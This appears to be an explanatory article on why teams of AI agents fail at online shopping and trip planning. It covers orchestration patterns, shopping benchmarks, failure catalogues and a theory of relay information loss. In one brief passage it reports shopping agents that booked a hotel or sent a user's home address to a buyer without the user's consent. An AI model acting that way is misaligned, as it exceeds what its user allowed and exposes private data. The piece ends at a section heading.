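# Why competent AI agents fail together in web browsing, shopping and trip planning

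## What are multi-agent systems for browsing, shopping and travel?

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose messages or actions affect one another's decisions. In browsing, shopping and travel, these systems search websites, compare products, place orders and plan itineraries. The agents may divide up one person's task, or one may act for the buyer and another for the shop. The system can produce a bad result even when each agent does its own job well. The cause then lies in what each agent passed to the others and which agent made the final decision.

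Each agent has a language model at its core, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the model chooses an action, such as searching for flights from Boston to Lisbon. The software carries out the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Then the model chooses again, until it has paid for a ticket, given up or stopped to ask a question. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls the surrounding software "scaffolding" and counts tools, memory and communication protocols as parts of it. The paper also notes that an agent is more flexible than older automation but often less predictable. An agent's principal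 is the person or firm it acts for.

An agent with many tools is still one agent. A tool, such as a currency converter or an airline's search form, takes an input and returns an output by a fixed procedure. One model reads every result and has the full history of the errand. Once a second agent takes over part of the work, no single model sees everything. A hotel agent, for example, chooses its own searches, discards most of what it finds and sends back a message. This message, usually a summary, is called a relay. If the relay leaves out that the hotel's front desk closes at ten, the agent that receives it can't allow for that unless it asks.

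The distinction between an agent and a tool can be unclear, because developers sometimes package an agent so that another agent can call it like a tool. It is useful to count a system as multi-agent if a second model chooses what to look up and what to pass on.

Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among others and combines or checks their work. Dividing the task lets several agents search at once, and each reads only the material for its own part. Reid and colleagues describe how firms also end up with multi-agent systems without planning to, because departments automate separately. The personnel agent that handles a new hire then has to deal with the IT agent that grants access and the finance agent that sets up the pay.

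### One principal or several

Suppose a traveller has $1,500 for a flight from Boston and four nights in Lisbon, where she must be at a wedding at noon on Saturday. She gives the job to a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget agent. All three work for her, so none gains by hiding anything from the others. Success is also easy to define as a trip she can afford that gets her to the wedding on time. When such a team fails, the likely causes are omissions, misunderstandings, plain errors and a poor division of the work.

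Reid and colleagues call this a governed setting, meaning that one organisation controls how every agent is set up. They limit their guide to this setting and leave open markets for later work, arguing that separate ownership makes coordination harder and creates new strategic risks. But they warn that agents can have conflicting goals even under one owner. For example, a hotel agent instructed to maximise guest ratings may spend money that the flight agent needed.

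In a market, by contrast, the shopper's agent seeks a low price and the seller's agent a high one. A seller's agent that doesn't reveal its lowest acceptable price is working as its principal intended. Whether a result is bad therefore depends on whose interests are being measured, since the shop counts a sale as a success even when the shopper overpays. Researchers have begun to study such markets in simulation. PaymentsJournal describes one that Microsoft ran with 100 virtual customers and 300 virtual businesses.

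The two cases also differ in who can fix them. The owner of a team can quickly change who reports to whom, but a shopper cannot change the rules of a market, which are set by the platform, the shops or the law.

Agents in a market can affect one another without exchanging messages. If ten thousand shopping agents all choose the same headphones, they affect one another through the headphones' stock and price.

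### Four ways to organise one trip

A system's interaction structure is the set of rules about who can send what to whom, in what order, and who decides. Four patterns are common for the Lisbon trip.

In the simplest design, the agents are independent workers. Each receives the traveller's request and works on it alone, and a final step, which may be only a program that pastes text together, merges their answers. This design is fast, and a mistake by the hotel agent cannot mislead the flight agent. But suppose the flight agent finds a good nonstop flight for $900 and the hotel agent finds a well-rated room at $720 for the four nights. Each price is far below the $1,500 budget, but together they come to $1,620. The budget agent may have divided the money sensibly, but the other agents did not see its plan before choosing. The total budget is a global constraint, a requirement that only the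 whole result can meet or break, and independent workers cannot check it until the choices have been made.

A central orchestrator can make the agents work in sequence. It can first ask the budget agent for a split, then give the flight agent a ceiling of $850, wait for the arrival time, and only then give the hotel agent $600 and a latest check-in hour. The specialists communicate only through the orchestrator, so it can add up the total cost, but they also depend on its instructions. If it leaves out the wedding, the flight agent may book an otherwise suitable flight that lands on Saturday afternoon.

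Peer agents that all talk to each other don't need such a go-between. The hotel agent can tell the flight agent directly that rooms are $40 a night cheaper from Sunday, and the flight agent can reply that Sunday is too late. But this arrangement creates more message traffic. An orchestrator with ten specialists needs ten channels, while ten peers have 45 possible pairs, since *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Every agent has more to read, the agents may keep repeating the same point, and the group needs a rule, such as a vote, for deciding that it has finished.

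A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator but also lets some agents message each other directly. For example, the flight and hotel agents might agree on dates and send them to the orchestrator for approval. This means the orchestrator has far fewer messages to relay, but it also creates a new way to fail, because the two agents can agree to move the trip by a day while the orchestrator is still working from the old dates.

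Names for these patterns vary. Reid and colleagues' guide lists a "centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates" and a "collaborative swarm", among others. The descriptions don't show which pattern performs best, so that has to be measured.

### When good agents make a bad system

A structural failure is a bad result that appears or disappears when the interaction structure changes and the agents stay the same. The overspend on the $1,620 trip is an example, because the same three agents would avoid it if an orchestrator set spending ceilings before anyone searched. If the flight agent cannot read a fare table, rearranging the team will not fix that. Real cases are often harder to separate, since a good checking step can catch an individual agent's mistake.

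A chain of competent agents can be unreliable partly because errors accumulate. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), assuming their errors are independent and nobody catches them. The same calculation applies to a single agent that takes five steps.

A developer judges an agent competent by how well it does the task it received. The hotel agent can perfectly carry out the task "Find a well-rated hotel for under $750", and a tester who examined the three Lisbon agents one at a time could give all of them full marks, even though none of them was assigned to keep the total under $1,500. Reid and colleagues state the general point: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents."

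They name six ways in which this happens inside a single organisation:

- One agent's unreliable work spreads through the network and gathers strength on the way.
- Messages lose information, get misread or turn into endless loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents endorse each other's errors when they should be checking them.
- An agent works from a wrong assumption about what another agent has seen or is trying to do.
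- Individually sensible goals add up to a poor result for everyone.

The guide is meant to help risk managers look for these mechanisms and estimate how likely they are. It doesn't cover how much damage each would do, because that depends on the deployment.

### What shoppers use in December 2026

According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the 2026 holidays were the first for which consumers had wide access to assistants that can search for deals and complete the purchase. The most prominent is Muse, which Meta released in the United States on 8 September. ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026) reports that Muse can open a web browser, fill in forms, book travel, negotiate and pay, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it buys anything.

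OpenAI's Instant Checkout let ChatGPT shop for a particular item, but it was prone to errors and few merchants adopted it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company retired it in March. OpenAI then partnered with Visa to let people link their cards to ChatGPT. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI launched a ChatGPT wallet that takes agents through retailers' own checkouts.

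Two small trials with real money give some idea of how these products behave, though neither is large enough to rank them. Reuters (2026) gave Muse $200 in November to buy presents for five fictional relatives and reported the results in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* Muse bought five items within the budget but got stuck 11 times while trying to complete a purchase. Two presents arrived by the deadline, two came a day late and one had still not come when the article appeared. The advertising group Dentsu gave Muse and OpenAI's Dot agent the same shopping missions around Black Friday. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports 22 orders worth $1,845.64 in all. Dentsu did not name a brand in ten of the missions. Muse considered only one brand in eight of those ten, and Dot considered fewer than two on average.

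Such purchases are still rare. The German trade outlet etailment, summarising a CNBC report, puts the agents' share at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide. NDTV Profit attributes the figure to the consultancy Bain and adds that the share by value is 0.2%, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of the average transaction. NDTV Profit writes "global transactions" rather than online ones, so it is a little uncertain which transactions the percentage covers. The software company Salesforce forecast that AI would influence a much larger share of sales, $75.8 billion or about a fifth of the total, in the week up to Cyber Monday. But "influence" includes people who ask a chatbot for ideas and then buy the product themselves, which is what most shoppers do, the commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace.

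These products mostly look like one agent with many tools rather than multi-agent systems. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, that holds "the agent" and the person's data. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that different users' agents cannot reach each other. However, a component named Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet and checks what Muse is about to do. The Next Web calls it a system, while Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) describes "a separate agent" that monitors planned actions. If the monitor runs on a language model, Muse is a modest multi-agent system, with one agent doing the work and another checking it, rather than a team of travel specialists.

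The underlying model, Muse Spark, could support such a team. When Meta unveiled it in April, Fortune (2026) reported that it can help orchestrate several subagents. However, that doesn't prove that a product built on the model uses them. The product that Meta explicitly describes this way is Muse Code, a tool for programmers in which it says multiple agents coordinate on every task.

Retailers have their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, but these talk to human customers. In the Reuters and Dentsu trials, the shopping agents dealt with websites and software connections. Buyers' agents mostly don't negotiate with sellers' agents yet, though the retail consultant Katherine Black told Marketplace that advertising might become something like bidding for an agent's purchase.

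### Which shops let agents in

Amazon blocked Muse in September. Users who tried to shop there through the agent saw a notice about "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s AI Agent Tried to Shop on Amazon. Amazon Wasn’t Having It*. Amazon cited security, saying that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because shoppers don't see ads when an agent browses for them. The Indian Express' *AI shopping agents could threaten Amazon and Walmart’s ad business* cites a projection that Amazon and Walmart together take 88% of the $74.4 billion that brands spend on advertising with American retailers. Amazon is also in court with the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon won an order against Comet in March, an appeals court overturned it in August, and the case continues.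 In early December, Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* said that Amazon was reportedly thinking of lifting its block on Muse.

Other blocks are accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes how puzzles meant to check that visitors are human stopped Muse at Walmart, a Meta partner that had not intended to block it. At the cosmetics chain Ulta, another partner, Muse failed three times to buy a skincare set. Ulta said automated security had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta denied that Ulta was blocking Muse. Since 15 September, Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, has also blocked agents from pages with advertisements on new sites unless the owners change the setting.

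| Merchant | Rules for outside agents, autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse | The Indian Express |
| Walmart | Admits Muse; shoppers sign in and can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200 | Reuters, Digiday |
| Sephora | Admits selected agents | NDTV Profit |
| Gap, Coach | Agents may browse but not check out | NDTV Profit |
| Kohl's | No purchases by outside agents; offers its own assistant | Reuters |
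| eBay | Prohibits buy-for-me agents without eBay's permission | Engadget |
| United Airlines | Prohibits outside agents from booking flights | Digiday |
| Delta | No connection for bookings by agents; has not confirmed whether it blocks particular ones | Engadget |

This patchwork matters when judging why an agent did badly. Muse offered the Reuters testers a $17 toy from Kohl's but could not buy it, and that failure is not evidence of how well Muse chooses toys. The patchwork also limits what an agent finds. An agent that cannot open half the shops will return the best offer from the other half, and the shopper may never learn that the search was partial.

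### Who pays for a wrong purchase

There is no common rule on who is responsible for an agent's actions, and several firms' terms put the risk on customers. Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by that shopper, Digiday reports. Best Buy's terms also make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to NDTV Profit. The chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login could be liable for the consequences.

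Some payment companies, by contrast, offer buyers some protection. American Express has introduced protection against eligible charges that result from an agent's error. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments firm Stripe. On eligible purchases, Link offers free returns, refunds when a price drops, and cover for lost or damaged goods. A shopper with the wrong toaster can probably return it, but a traveller with a non-refundable flight on the wrong day is less well protected, because free returns are little help to her and it is unclear what counts as "eligible".

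Muse asks for approval before it buys, which makes the shopper the last check on the order and presumably makes it harder to argue afterwards that the agent acted alone. But agents do not always ask. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions agents that, without the users' consent, booked a hotel or sent a home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. Shops worry about the opposite case, in which a customer authorises a purchase, forgets about it and calls to complain.

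### How often the agent itself chooses badly

Visa published a benchmark for AI shopping on 5 November 2026. Visa tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance, with three attempts at each. The customer doesn't state all her important requirements at first. In the television task, she mentions a brand that a relative recommended, and the model has to ask questions to learn that she also has a budget, needs a particular video format for family recordings and wants to play games. To pass, a model must uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

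The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%. Asking questions seems to matter a lot, since the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The models were only partly consistent across attempts, passing all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. That figure would have been 57.2%, the overall pass rate, if each model had always repeated its result on a given task, and about 19% if every attempt had been an independent draw at that rate.

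Accounts of the failed runs differ. Visa's announcement says that 54% of them ended with the AI "making a purchase", having either recommended something unsuitable or not uncovered all the requirements. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* includes both explanations. NDTV Profit says only that agents purchased products that did not match what the customer had stated, and etailment says that the wrong product ended up in the basket. These shorter versions overstate the result in two ways. Visa says that it will extend the test to checkout, payment and order placement in future, so the "purchase" in this first round was a decision to buy, and no order was placed. A run could also fail when the product was suitable, if the model had chosen it without asking enough. Multiplying the 54% by the share of runs that failed gives about 23% of all runs ending in a decision to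 buy that was either wrong or made without enough information.

Visa sells payment services for AI agents and has an interest in showing that the field needs standards, though its figures reflect poorly on the agents it hopes to serve. The main limit for studying multi-agent systems is that Visa scored each model on its own conversation with a customer, with no other agents on its team and no seller's agent to deal with. The 42.8% therefore measures how often single agents go wrong without other agents to help or hinder them.

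## How can a failure of the team be told from a failure of one agent?

A team built from agents like the ones Visa tested has their weaknesses, so a failed trip does not by itself show that the team was badly arranged. To separate the two causes, a tester can keep the model, tools, tasks and budget the same, change only the interaction structure, and see whether the failure changes. Suppose the three Lisbon agents overspend on 40 out of 100 trips as independent workers and on 5 under an orchestrator. Most of the overspending would then come from the structure. If they overspend on 40 trips either way, the trouble probably lies in the model, the tools or the task, although another arrangement might still fix it.

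The comparison is necessary because single agents produce many of the same symptoms as teams.

### What goes wrong with only one agent

*AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems from 2024 and 2025 on shopping tasks on the open web. Four were chatbots with a search engine attached, such as ChatGPT Search, and four were agents that click through live websites. The researchers built each shopper's profile from a real person's Amazon purchases and reviews, then turned it into a checklist covering details such as brand, price and style. A language model judged whether each recommended product met each item on the checklist. No system scored above 38% in any scenario.

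Depending on the system, between 25% and 59% of recommendations failed because the link was wrong, which left no product to judge. Most of the bad links were invented addresses that led to an error page, and the others led to search results or similar pages. The web-clicking agents also tended to stop early after landing on a poor product page. Given an exact product title, Claude Sonnet 4 with search found the right brand and type 86% of the time, but its recommendations met only 38% of the checklist.

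In about 70% of the failures on price, the product was over the shopper's budget. Kim and colleagues suggest that prices differ between variants of a product, and that the agents struggle to add up a base price, shipping, tax and discounts that appear in different places. The $1,620 Lisbon trip, in which nobody checked the total, had a similar result. But here a single agent had access to every part of the price, so going over budget does not by itself show bad teamwork.

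An agent working alone can also replan poorly. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) tested agents on 150 detailed requests, which could combine product features, search filters and a sorting order. The best web agent met all the requirements of a request 32% of the time. When a very specific search returned nothing, agents seldom tried a broader one, and some kept clicking a button that did nothing. One agent could not filter by price because it had no way to drag a slider, which is a fault in its tools rather than in the model's judgement.

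*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separated planning from execution by giving the agent a correct plan, based on experts' annotations, for each of 104 tasks on live websites. A bad plan could not be the cause of failure, yet the best of three small models completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its direct jumps to a web address led nowhere. The success rates of such small models are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026, but the method of holding one part constant to isolate another is useful for any agent.

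A single round of replanning helped considerably in that experiment, which seems to conflict with the complaint in *DeepShop*. The difference may be that Aghzal and colleagues used a separate step to check whether the agent had reached each subgoal and to start a revision if it kept failing. The *DeepShop* agents mostly had to notice for themselves that they were stuck.

Newer models still have trouble when shoppers don't state all their requirements. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when a request left at most one requirement implicit, and 27.2% when it left three or more. GPT-5.4, the strongest model with results broken down this way, fell from 59.1% to 31.2%.

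Changing only the model shows how much of a failure is due to the model. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* tested nine recent models on buying Christmas presents from shelves of ten listings. On about half of the 6,156 trips, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price at most a quarter of the others'. Claude Opus never bought it, and Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. This is one author's test in an invented shop, but such a wide gap on the same shelves is strong evidence that the choice of model mattered.

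Besides the model, the fake's position and the wording of the request affected how often the agents bought it. They bought it 65% of the time when it came first on the shelf and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else. The rate was 53% when they were asked for "the best value" and 19% when they were given no preference.

### How surroundings change a lone agent's choice

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University measured this kind of influence in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, Market Business News reports. Eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately, such as the price or package weight. The researchers varied whether each request carried a simulated cost of $10, and whether the instructions clearly asked for the lowest price per unit of weight or stated the goal more vaguely. The figures below show the share of sessions in which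 the models chose the product with the lowest unit price, averaged across the eight models.

| Instructions | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

The same models, choosing among the same products, went from mostly right to mostly wrong when product details became harder to check. When the instruction was vague and the details were hard to check, they often bought without checking the package's weight, which is needed to compare unit prices. A clearer instruction restored most of the lost accuracy.

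The test is artificial because it charges $10 to read a label and puts dollars and cents in separate fields. Wadi and Ma repeated part of it with the price in one field, and the models could still skip the weight. The exact size of the effect probably won't carry over to commercial assistants, but an effect in the same direction is plausible because real agents also work under limits on time, money and the number of steps.

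Tool-Lab tested a lone agent, which has no interaction structure to change, so it does not show a structural failure in the sense used here. It is still important for judging teams, because developers who replace one agent with several usually change the budget and the instructions too. Either change alone can greatly affect a result. In Tool-Lab, changing the cost of looking moved the result by 60 percentage points, and changing the wording moved it by 54.

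### What a fair comparison holds constant

The most common trap is compute, the amount of model work that goes into an answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose giving the same small task to several agents and taking a majority vote. Suppose one attempt is wrong 5% of the time, errors are independent, and each attempt is simply right or wrong. A vote of five then goes wrong only if at least three are wrong:

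10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The error rate has fallen from one in 20 to about one in 860 without any agent sending another a message. This assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is generous because copies of a model tend to fail on the same inputs. One agent that made five separate attempts and chose the most common answer would do as well. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single model gained 17.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems this way. A team of five should therefore be compared with one agent that has five times the budget, since beating one agent that makes one attempt may only show that more attempts help.

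The opposite mistake is to give the team too small a budget. If three specialists split one agent's budget and also use some of it to read each other's messages, each can run fewer searches. Tool-Lab suggests that they may then skip details they would otherwise have checked. A tester can reasonably fix the total budget to learn which arrangement uses it better, or fix the budget per agent to learn whether extra agents add anything, but only fixing the total isolates the effect of the team's structure.

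The budget also includes reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a page. More reasoning effort weakened this tendency in every model that showed it. A tester who ran a lone agent at low effort and a team at high effort could therefore credit teamwork for finding a hotel halfway down the page when the higher effort was the cause.

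A difference in prompts can also be mistaken for an effect of the team. Suppose a lone agent is asked to "Find me a good deal in Lisbon", while the hotel agent on a team is asked to "Find the lowest total for four nights, including taxes". If the team finds the cheaper room, the clearer request may be the reason. In a fair test, the lone agent would get that request too. The prompts will still differ somewhat, because agents on a team have to be told whom they can message. But if an orchestrator wrote the clearer request during the run, the improvement is an effect of the team's structure, because passing on better instructions is part of an orchestrator's job.

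The comparison also has to rule out luck. The models in Visa's benchmark often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another, so one good run by a team and one bad run by a single agent prove very little. The team and the single agent each need many runs on the same tasks.

Even a clear result applies only to the agents tested. A careful flight agent might ask about the total budget without prompting, and a team of such agents could avoid the Lisbon overspend without an orchestrator. If changing the team's structure fixes a failure and so does changing the model, both contributed to it. A failure that is structural with this year's models may disappear with next year's.

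### What the catalogues of failures can tell

Some researchers have run such comparisons on trip-planning teams and between teams and single agents. Others have sorted failures into types using the traces of failed runs, which are full records of what each agent wrote and did.

The best-known catalogue is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues. Patel and colleagues describe its dataset as having more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks for building teams, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Each category can contain ordinary model errors, even though its name suggests a structural problem. The examples in the table follow Patel and colleagues' summary, and the last two columns apply the controlled test to them.

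| MAST category | Example | A change that would test for structure | A sign that the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | A task goes to the wrong agent | Send it to another agent | The right agent receives it and still fails |
| Misalignment between agents | Communication breaks down | Pass on full results instead of a summary | The agent receives the full results and misreads them |
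| Task verification | Nobody checks the output | Add a checking step | The checker sees the mistake and approves it |

Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove all 14 failure modes, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. They also noted that the same model working alone often outperformed the team. This comparison is a rough form of the controlled test, and it is persuasive if the lone agent had no more compute than the team. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the argument needs fresh tests.

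*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower range of failures but explains their causes in more detail. The researchers studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

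They sorted the errors into six broad categories:

- reasoning about the task
- communication
- reaching agreement
- recovering from mistakes
- coordinating the group
- using tools and evidence

One debate could have several labels. Language models did most of the labelling, but the researchers checked it on 200 failed debates, each read by three people. These readers described the errors in their own words before they saw the catalogue, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

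Failures to recover appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, but this figure is less informative than it looks because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered from its mistakes. It is more useful to look for the same errors in debates that ended well. Pitre and colleagues checked 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
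|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups of debates, so their presence alone does not explain why some debates failed. The groups differed in whether the agents caught the errors. Consistent with this, individual errors were most frequent in the first round, and problems with agreement became more frequent in the second, after the agents had read each other's answers.

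Pitre and colleagues also compared set-ups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions, and the results suggest that the structure of the debate did not cause the failures. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Adding a hierarchy made the agents switch back and forth less but did not lower the overall failure rate, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting the agents look up evidence did help, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

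Most of these "communication failures" were therefore not structural by the controlled test, at least for the changes the researchers tried. Agreeing too early happens between agents, but in these debates giving the agents evidence was the better remedy. A label in a catalogue records where a failure became visible, which may not be where it was caused.

This may not fully carry over, because all the set-ups were forms of debate and the agents ran on open-weight models, some of them very small. Debaters work on the same question, whereas a flight agent and a hotel agent have different tasks and information. Changing who talks to whom could matter more when each agent knows something the others need.

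### Why it is hard to name the culprit

A developer with one failed run usually wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this problem "failure attribution". *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the flight agent misreads an arrival date and the hotel agent then books the wrong nights, the misreading is the decisive error, because the hotel agent would have booked the right nights without it.

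Language models have been poor at finding that step. Wang and colleagues report that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, leading methods identified the right step in about 15% of ten-step traces, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as traces approached 100 steps, a length an agent browsing several shops could easily reach.

Wang and colleagues say that earlier methods often blamed small slips that the team could have repaired, such as an incomplete search. In their method, a language model lists the suspicious steps, graphs which steps depended on which, and then estimates what would have happened if the team had got everything right up to a given point and carried on as before from there. On Who&When, the method was up to 8.27% more accurate at finding the right step than the best earlier methods.

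The method is weak because a model predicts how the corrected run would go, without anyone running it. The method also uses the correct final answer, which is available for benchmark questions but not for a traveller's request for "a nice hotel near the old town". A developer can get stronger evidence by restarting the real agents from the corrected step several times, at least in a simulated shop where prices and stock stay the same.

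There may also be no single agent at fault. Either a $780 flight or a $600 hotel would have fixed the $1,620 trip by bringing the total down to $1,500. The rule about the earliest action assigns the fault to whichever agent chose first, so reversing their order would shift it to the other agent, even though neither disobeyed an instruction.

Now suppose that the flight also lands after the wedding. Neither a cheaper hotel nor an earlier flight at the same price would fix both the budget and the arrival time. For failures with several causes, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a measure of how much worse it is to miss the wedding than to overspend by $120, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't provide.

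The best repair for the original trip might be a message from the budget agent giving each of the other agents a spending limit before they began to search. No agent sent that message, so a method that must choose among the steps recorded in the trace cannot identify it.

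## Why can specialists each do their part and still plan a bad trip?

A team of trip-planning agents in a real experiment overspent in much the same way as the Lisbon team. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked the team to plan a three-day trip for one person from Oakland to Tucson on a $1,400 budget. One agent looked for transport, then three others looked for accommodation, restaurants and attractions, and a planner combined their findings. When every agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the three models in the study, the itinerary cost $1,599. The same model stayed within the budget when it worked through the same stages as a single agent that could see the whole history.

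The four specialists had no way to keep to the budget because the experimenters withheld it from them. A program split each traveller's request into short briefs. The accommodation agent's brief gave the number of people, the city and any house rules or room type, and the other briefs were just as narrow. None mentioned the $1,400 limit, so no specialist forgot it or failed to pass it on.

It is less clear whether the final planner had the budget figure. In their account of this trip, Yu and colleagues describe the budget as hidden from all the team's sub-agents, but elsewhere they say they kept it for the final assembly. Even with the figure, the planner would have been choosing among options the specialists had gathered without it. Qwen's two plans used the same outbound flight and had the traveller drive home, but differed in the room and some of the meals. The room was probably the main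 reason for the overspend, though the paper doesn't itemise the costs.

GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gave the opposite result on the same trip. Its team planned the trip within budget, while the single agent left the accommodation blank on both nights. The team's specialists hadn't seen the budget either, so they presumably stayed within it by luck.

### What a relay leaves out

Yu and colleagues explain such reversals with a theory of what happens when one agent hands over to another. Suppose the flight agent on the Lisbon trip has finished and the hotel agent takes over. The theory needs four symbols:

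- *M* is the flight agent's full context: everything it has read and written, including the fares it rejected.
- *m* is the relay, the summary that it sends to the hotel agent.
- *X* is the hotel agent's own instruction.
- *Y* is the hotel agent's target, the choice of hotel and nights that it ought to arrive at.

The theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *H*(*M*) is the total information in the flight agent's context. *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*) is how much that context would help the hotel agent reach its target, beyond what its own instruction already provides, and *I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*) is how much the relay helps. The difference between these two is the relay information loss:

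loss = *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*) − *I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*)

The loss cannot be negative, because the flight agent writes the relay from its own context, so the relay can't contain more information about the target than that context does. The loss is zero when the relay includes everything in the context that bears on the choice of hotel. If the flight lands at 11 p.m. and the relay gives only the date, the loss is positive, since the hotel agent may pick a hotel whose front desk closes at 10 p.m.

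A relay should be both short and useful. To balance the two, the theory borrows a standard tool called the information bottleneck, which gives each relay a score. Lower scores are better:

score = *I*(*M*; *m*) − β × *I*(*m*; *Y* | *X*)

The first term measures how much of the full context the relay keeps, and the second rewards useful content. The weight β (beta) sets how much a useful bit is worth relative to the burden of reading one more bit. Yu and colleagues suggest that β is small for a weak model, which a long context easily confuses, and large for a strong one, which can pick out the relevant parts.

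If the flight agent hands over its whole context, *m* equals *M* and the score is *H*(*M*) − β × *I*(*M*; *Y* | *X*). Subtracting the score of the shorter relay from this gives the gain from splitting the work between agents with separate contexts:

gain = *H*(*M* | *m*) − β × loss

*H*(*M* | *m*) is the information in the full context *M* that an agent can't recover from the relayed message *m* alone. Splitting the work therefore helps when the benefit of dropping that information outweighs the loss of whatever was useful in it.

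The equation is true by construction because it only rearranges the score. It doesn't show that the score tracks how well agents perform. The useful information a relay omits can't exceed the total it omits, *H*(*M* | *m*), so the gain can be negative only if β is above 1. Suppose the flight agent's context holds 5,000 bits and the relay keeps 200 of them but omits the ten or so that give the minute of landing. The gain is then 4,800 − 10β, which is negative only if β is above 480. Without a value for β, nobody can use the equation to predict whether a given team will do worse than one agent.

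### Longer relays and later agents

If agents could relay messages of any length, a team could do what a single agent does. Suppose a single agent's run is split into consecutive stretches, each done by a different worker running the same model. The first worker receives the traveller's complete request, does its stretch and passes on everything it has read and written. The second worker then has the same context the single agent would have had, so it can continue in the same way, and the last worker reaches the same answer. On this argument, dividing a task into stretches neither helps nor harms by itself, and any difference comes from what the relayed messages leave out.

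In practice, the messages agents pass along are much shorter than the contexts behind them, and a message can include everything the next agent needs but omit something a later agent needs. Suppose one agent books a flight to Lisbon, a second books the hotel, and a third books the transfer from the airport. The hotel agent may need only the arrival date to choose the nights, so the flight agent sends only that. The transfer agent also needs the arrival hour, which the hotel agent can't pass on because it never received it.

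Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which this problem does not arise. First, the middle agent's result must include everything the later agent needs from the first agent's context. Second, the later agent's instruction must not change which details the middle agent needed. Budgets easily break the first condition. A hotel agent can choose the right nights without knowing the fare, so its result may leave the fare out, but the agent that adds up the trip's cost needs it.

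### One agent, one agent in stages, and a team

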